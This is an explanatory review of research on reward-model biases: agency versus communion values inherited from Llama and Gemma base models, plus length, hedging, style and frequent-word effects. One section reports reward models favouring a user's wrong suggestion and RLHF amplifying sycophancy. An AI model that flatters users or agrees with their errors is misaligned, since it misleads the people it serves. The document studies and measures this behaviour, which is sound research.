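In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabularies have about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code. This produces a complete ranking of one-token answers, which would be impossible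 for essays because there are too many to score.

Three of the ten were Generalizable Reward Models by Yang and colleagues. They trained two of these on the same comparisons, one from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and the other from a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The Gemma version scored forms of "love" highest, and "felicity", "wonder" and "hope" nearly as high. The Llama version gave its highest score to "freedom" and also scored "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" highly.

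At the top of the Llama list, "freedom" scored only slightly higher than "love". Lower-case "freedom" scored 3.36 and "LOVE" in capitals 3.25, a gap that gives "freedom" a 53% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry formula. "Love" with only its first letter capitalised scored 2.67, so capitalisation mattered about five times as much as the choice between the two words. The contrast is clearer in the Gemma list, where no form of "freedom" reached the top 20.

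For each pair of the ten models, the researchers calculated Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that both models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. They then tested what predicted a high τ. The team's follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reports that sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variance.

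That figure includes the effects of everything that varies with the base model. When Christian and colleagues included several factors in one regression in 2025, closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard had a coefficient of 0.69 and a shared base model only 0.05. The two effects are hard to separate in this sample. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th, while the six Llama models have 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th. Models close together on the leaderboard therefore tend to share a base and a size. The ten models make only 45 pairs, which are not independent because each model appears in nine of them.

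### Agency and communion

The follow-up used 54 questions instead of one, and it replaced the impressions about "love" and "freedom" with word lists that psychologists had validated. Psychologists use "agency" for concerns with individual goals, as in "success", "skills" and "freedom", and "communion" for concerns with relationships, as in "love", "friends" and "family". Christian and colleagues had the same ten reward models rank 263 such words as answers to the questions. Half of the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations such as "the greatest thing in the world" and "the most terrible thing of all time".

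Llama reward models ranked agency words higher as answers to the positive questions than Gemma reward models did, and Gemma reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which rules out the explanation that Llama models give agency words higher scores whatever the question.

The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages of the two families were about four tenths of a standard deviation apart. If the ranks followed bell curves of equal width, a rank drawn from the family that favours a category would be the better of the two about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The families therefore overlap a great deal. The gap is more visible among the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most when a policy is trained for high scores. On average, the ten best tokens of a Gemma reward model included 5 communion words and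 no agency words. The Llama models averaged 3.67 and 2.33, so even they had more communion words, such as "love", than agency words, such as "freedom", among their top tokens.

The team also compared how the models ranked words from a dictionary of moral terms. On the positive questions, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction whether the question was about the best or the worst thing, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a value.

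### The same difference in the base models

The scalar head is new, so an inherited preference has to come through the body. If it does, the base models should show a similar preference in their next-token probabilities. Christian and colleagues checked this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. Llama ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma the communion nouns, and the preferences again reversed on the negative questions. This pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained models.

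They then looked for the words on which the two models differ most. For this they took the probability ratio from direct preference optimisation and applied it to two unrelated models instead of one model before and after training. If Gemma gives a token the probability *p* and Llama gives it *q*, then log *q* − log *p* is, up to a scale and a constant, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Very rare tokens spoil this measure, because tiny probabilities can have enormous ratios. The team therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

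score = ½(*p* + *q*) × (log *q* − log *p*)

If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.04 and Llama gives it 0.40, the log-ratio is log 10 = 2.30, the average probability is 0.22, and the score, their product, is 0.51. A fragment of code with probabilities of 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁸ has a log-ratio of 9.21, four times as large, although both models would almost never write it. Its average probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so its score is only about 0.00000005.

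These probabilities are invented, but the measured score of "Freedom" was 0.504, the highest of 85,517 tokens. "Love" came second to last at −0.386, ahead of only a pair of asterisks, the marker for bold type. To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original in the chat format used for training, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

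"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. The gap mostly grew with size. With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama, the score of "Freedom" rose from 0.504 against the smallest Gemma to 1.294 against the largest. Larger models could produce this trend without having stronger values, just by putting more probability on the same word. That leaves less for every other word, and the log-ratio grows as *p* shrinks.

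### Reward models that differ only in their base

Released reward models differ in their training comparisons and settings as well as their base models. To isolate the effect of the base model, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings for both models in a pair. All runs used the Bradley–Terry loss and low-rank adapters of rank 32, and made two passes through the data. One pair was trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the developer Skywork. The others were trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, which doesn't overlap with Skywork's collection.

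During the Skywork runs, the researchers saved a copy of the network every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary on the original "greatest thing" question. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training, before it had closed. During training, the Gemma model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy".

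With 16 comparisons per step, the fourth checkpoint comes after 64,000 comparisons, before the end of the first pass, so seeing the same pairs a second time did little to narrow the gap. More new pairs did help, and the team estimates that it took roughly 100,000 or more to mitigate the gap. Only the largest dataset exceeded that number, and each combination of base model and dataset appears once in the results, so the threshold is based on a single pair of runs.

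The threshold did not hold for a third model family. A reward model the team trained from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. The gap between it and the Llama model did not narrow during the Skywork run, even after 106,000 comparisons, and if anything grew.

Yang and colleagues' Generalizable Reward Models also showed a wide gap between Gemma and Llama versions, despite training on more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep the unembedding and a text loss that protects the body's pretrained features. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may also protect the base model's values, which would be an unwelcome side effect of a method that improves accuracy. This explanation is a guess, because they had no ordinary reward models trained on the same data for comparison. It would also apply to the best-known example in this research, the "love"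 and "freedom" models, which are both Generalizable Reward Models.

### How far the inference reaches

The audit of ten released models shows an association, but model size might explain it, since the Gemma models were mostly much larger than the Llama models. The retraining experiment provides causal evidence. It used the same comparisons and settings throughout, so the differences must come from the starting models or from chance, and chance is unlikely because the gap recurred in the same direction across datasets.

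But every reward model in the experiment started from a model that its developer had already instruction-tuned. The claim that the bias begins in pretraining therefore depends on the next-token probabilities, which showed the same pattern before instruction tuning. These probabilities are good evidence about the language models, but whether a reward model built directly on the pretrained Llama would favour agency remains untested.

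Low-rank adapters may have helped the bias survive, because they restrict how training can change each weight matrix. Christian and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with all weights free to change. The models they trained were also small, with 2 or 3 billion parameters. They respond that the released reward models range up to 27 billion parameters and that the difference in probabilities extends to models with 70 billion. These findings make it unlikely that the bias is peculiar to small models, but they don't show how many comparisons a large model would need to lose it. A larger model might well learn faster from the same data.

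The most serious limitation is the use of single words as responses. Preference collections consist mainly of full responses to ordinary requests, so they provide little evidence about whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". The base model's hidden states can affect the ranking most where the comparisons don't settle it. Razin and colleagues' analysis suggests that a one-word answer may gain or lose reward mostly because its hidden state resembles those of the training responses, and different base models represent words differently. The same reward models might agree much more when comparing two paragraphs of medical advice.

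The team replies that longer answers gave similar results in 2025, when Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens in a response, guided by the gradient of the score. The highest-scoring short answers it found to the "greatest thing" question were built around "LIFE" and "LOVE", and a longer one praised "authentic Love" in broken English. These searches used the 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, so they extend the finding about Gemma to longer answers but don't test the difference between Gemma and Llama. Strings found this way are also nothing like the responses a policy writes.

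The researchers did not train policies with their reward models either. They argue that the highest-scoring tokens will shape what a policy says. This is plausible, but the KL penalty and the policy's own pretraining would also shape its output.

### Value trade-offs in policies

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tracked a different set of values through training, in policies rather than reward models. They used a task from research on politeness. Someone has baked a cake, and the speaker privately rates it from one to five stars. The model has to pick what the speaker would say from eight options, which are four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing".

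A statistical model of polite speech turns these choices into weights. It assumes that the speaker picks an utterance *u* with a probability proportional to exp(α*U*), where

*U* = ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × self-presentation

The information term is high when a listener could infer the true rating from *u*. The kindness term is high when *u* would lead the listener to believe the rating is good. The self-presentation term is high when the listener would infer the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimated the weights of these terms from each model's answers at regular points during training.

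Policies were trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in eight combinations of base model, preference collection and training method. There were two preference collections and two methods, direct preference optimisation and a reinforcement learning algorithm. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. Policies from Qwen put more weight on information and less on self-presentation than those from Llama, and training on the same comparisons didn't make them converge. The Skywork runs showed a similar pattern of early movement followed by a lasting gap.

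The preference comparisons also affected the models' values. Both base models ended with more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback, whose labels stress truthfulness and following instructions, and more on kindness after training on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. Murthy and colleagues judged from curves that the base model may matter more, but they didn't calculate how much of the variance each factor explained. Their design pairs each base model with each dataset, so it can separate the two effects for policies. It can't do so for reward models because every reinforcement learning run used the same reward model, ArmoRM.

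*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) took a similar approach to cognitive biases in language models. It separated the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and random variation, and found that pretraining was the main cause of the biases. Both results make inheritance in reward models more plausible, but neither measures it.

### Length, hedging and agreement with the user

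Some faults in reward models look much the same across different base models, which makes the base model a less obvious cause. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five released reward models. Three belong to Skywork's second series and share a training pipeline but start from different bases. A fourth, by Malik and colleagues, starts from Llama 3.1 8B, like one of the Skywork models. The fifth is the Open Assistant project's older model, built on the encoder DeBERTa. The set therefore makes it possible to compare models that share their training but not their base, as well as models trained differently from the same base.

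To test the effect of length, the researchers paired wrong solutions to school mathematics problems (about 184 words) with correct ones that were either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. To test sycophancy, they added a wrong answer suggested by the user to questions that the reward model otherwise got right. The table's length and hedging columns give the change, in percentage points, in how often the correct answer won. The last column gives the percentage of cases in which the reward model favoured the user's wrong answer.

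| Reward model | Base | Padded answer | Hedged answer | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama 3.1 8B | −7.5 | −27.1 | 30.8 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 8B | −13.9 | −23.1 | 23.7 |
| Skywork | Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 | 43.1 |
| Malik and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | −25.0 | −22.6 | 58.3 |
| Open Assistant | DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 | 63.3 |

Open Assistant's model rewarded padding, while the four newer ones penalised it. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers overcorrecting for the old preference for long answers when they curated their comparisons. The results suggest that the penalty comes from reward training, because the three Skywork models differ by at most 6.4 points despite their different bases, while the two models built on Llama 3.1 differ by 17.5 points. The penalty may be specific to mathematics, since all four newer models still tended to score longer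 responses higher on the broader RewardBench 2.

Sycophancy shows a similar pattern. Changing the base from Llama to Qwen, with the same training and nearly the same size, altered the rate by 7.1 points, while changing the training on the same base altered it by 27.5. The small Qwen model also followed wrong suggestions much more often than the large one. These comparisons are between single models. They can separate the effect of the base from that of everything done afterwards, but not the effect of the preference data from that of the training settings, because Skywork's pipeline differs from that of Malik and colleagues in more than its data.

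All five reward models gave lower scores to correct answers that expressed uncertainty, and neither the shared base model nor the shared pipeline stood out. Since every model has this fault, the cause could be human labellers, who may reward confidence, or something common to all pretraining text. Comparing base models can't show which explanation is right.

Other work points to the labels as a source of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used prompts containing a misconception, sampled 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for a similar share of prompts across reward models with quite different architectures. A quirk of one base model is therefore an unlikely cause, though a bias common to all of them remains possible.

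*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a reward model that scores responses on a rubric of named behaviours, each with its own coefficient. When the model was fitted to preference labels, the coefficient for sycophancy was positive, so the labels must have favoured it. Gemma had produced those labels using a written constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy. A language model's leanings can therefore enter a reward model through the labels it produces as well as through the weights it supplies. Developers who use one model to label comparisons and another as the base may inherit the leanings of both.

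### Favoured styles and frequent words

A reward model might favour text that sounds like its base model. Fein and colleagues tested this with 4,800 responses and ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For each response and language model, they calculated the log-probability per byte and subtracted the median for the other nine models. A positive difference means the response is more typical of that model than of the others. They then correlated these differences with the reward models' scores.

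All five reward models had their highest correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (0.18 to 0.37), although none was built on it. The two based on Llama 3.1 had correlations of 0.19 and 0.11 with their own base, and the two based on Qwen3 had correlations of 0.06 and −0.05 with theirs. If style preferences came mainly from the base, these correlations should have been the highest.

The pattern is consistent with preferences learned from comparisons, since many public collections include text by popular open models. It could also reflect quality, if responses typical of Qwen2.5-7B are better. The design can therefore provide evidence that the reward models don't simply inherit the base model's style, but it can't show that the data caused the preference. The result also disagrees somewhat with a finding by Malik and colleagues, whose reward models ranked responses from their own lineage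 slightly higher on average.

A preference for frequent words is more plausibly inherited from the base model. In the 2025 audit, Christian and colleagues compared each word's score with how often it occurs in English. Common words scored significantly higher in all ten reward models when the prompt asked for "the best thing ever", in eight for "the greatest" and in seven for "the worst". Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this effect. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

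The researchers suspect that the reward models' bias toward common words comes from pretraining, which teaches a network to give those words high probabilities. This is reasonable, but the preferred responses in a training set also consist largely of common words. The researchers had no reward models with the same base model and different comparison data, or with different base models and the same comparison data, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

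The same audit found another fault common to Gemma and Llama reward models, which both gave terms for minority groups some of their lowest scores as answers to the "greatest thing" question. The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people vote on which of two things they rank higher. Of about 7,500 items, "Black people" ranked about 203rd among human voters and 6,591st on average among the reward models. The researchers suggest that harmlessness training is responsible, because such terms often appear in rejected responses. However, pretraining text also contains many hostile uses of these terms, and the audit doesn't rule it out as a source.

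### Artefacts memorised from the comparisons

The clearest evidence that reward models learn bias from preference data comes from an experiment that keeps the base model fixed and changes the training comparisons. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B on overlapping parts of the same collection of comparisons. For each comparison, 20 of the models trained on it and the other five did not. Memorisation is the average probability that the 20 models give to the response people chose, minus the average probability that the five give it. If those averages are 0.90 and 0.55, memorisation is 0.35.

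The researchers measured memorisation in two collections of 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons, and related it to features of the responses and the people who chose between them. In the smaller collection, 21 language models had written the responses, and which model wrote a response was one of the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models had learned to recognise the language models' styles and scored the popular ones highly. When a person chose the response of a less popular model, the reward models usually predicted that choice correctly only if they had trained on that comparison. This supports the idea that the style preferences in released reward models come at least partly from comparisons.

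In the larger collection, a single language model wrote all the responses, so the reward models could not use its style as a cue. They did worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most secondary education. These people wrote about the same topics as everyone else and were as proficient in English, but almost all were recruited in a second round. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised a trace of how the dataset was assembled, which does not help predict anyone else's preferences.

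The reward models also relied on simple cues for new comparisons, favouring longer and more complex responses and those that complied with the request. They had to memorise the exceptions, such as cases where the preferred response was a refusal or a single word.

The design separates the data's effect on memorisation from the base model's, since the two groups of reward models differ systematically only in whether they trained on a given comparison. The links to particular features are correlations, and the estimates are noisy because there are only five models for each left-out comparison. The design is less informative about length and compliance, because a preference on unseen pairs could come from the remaining comparisons or from a chat model's existing tendency to write long, obliging answers. The researchers reached the same conclusions in a reduced version with a larger Llama, but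 they did not try another model family. Repeating the experiment on the same comparisons with Gemma or Qwen as the base model would show whether the preference for length and compliance changes with the base.
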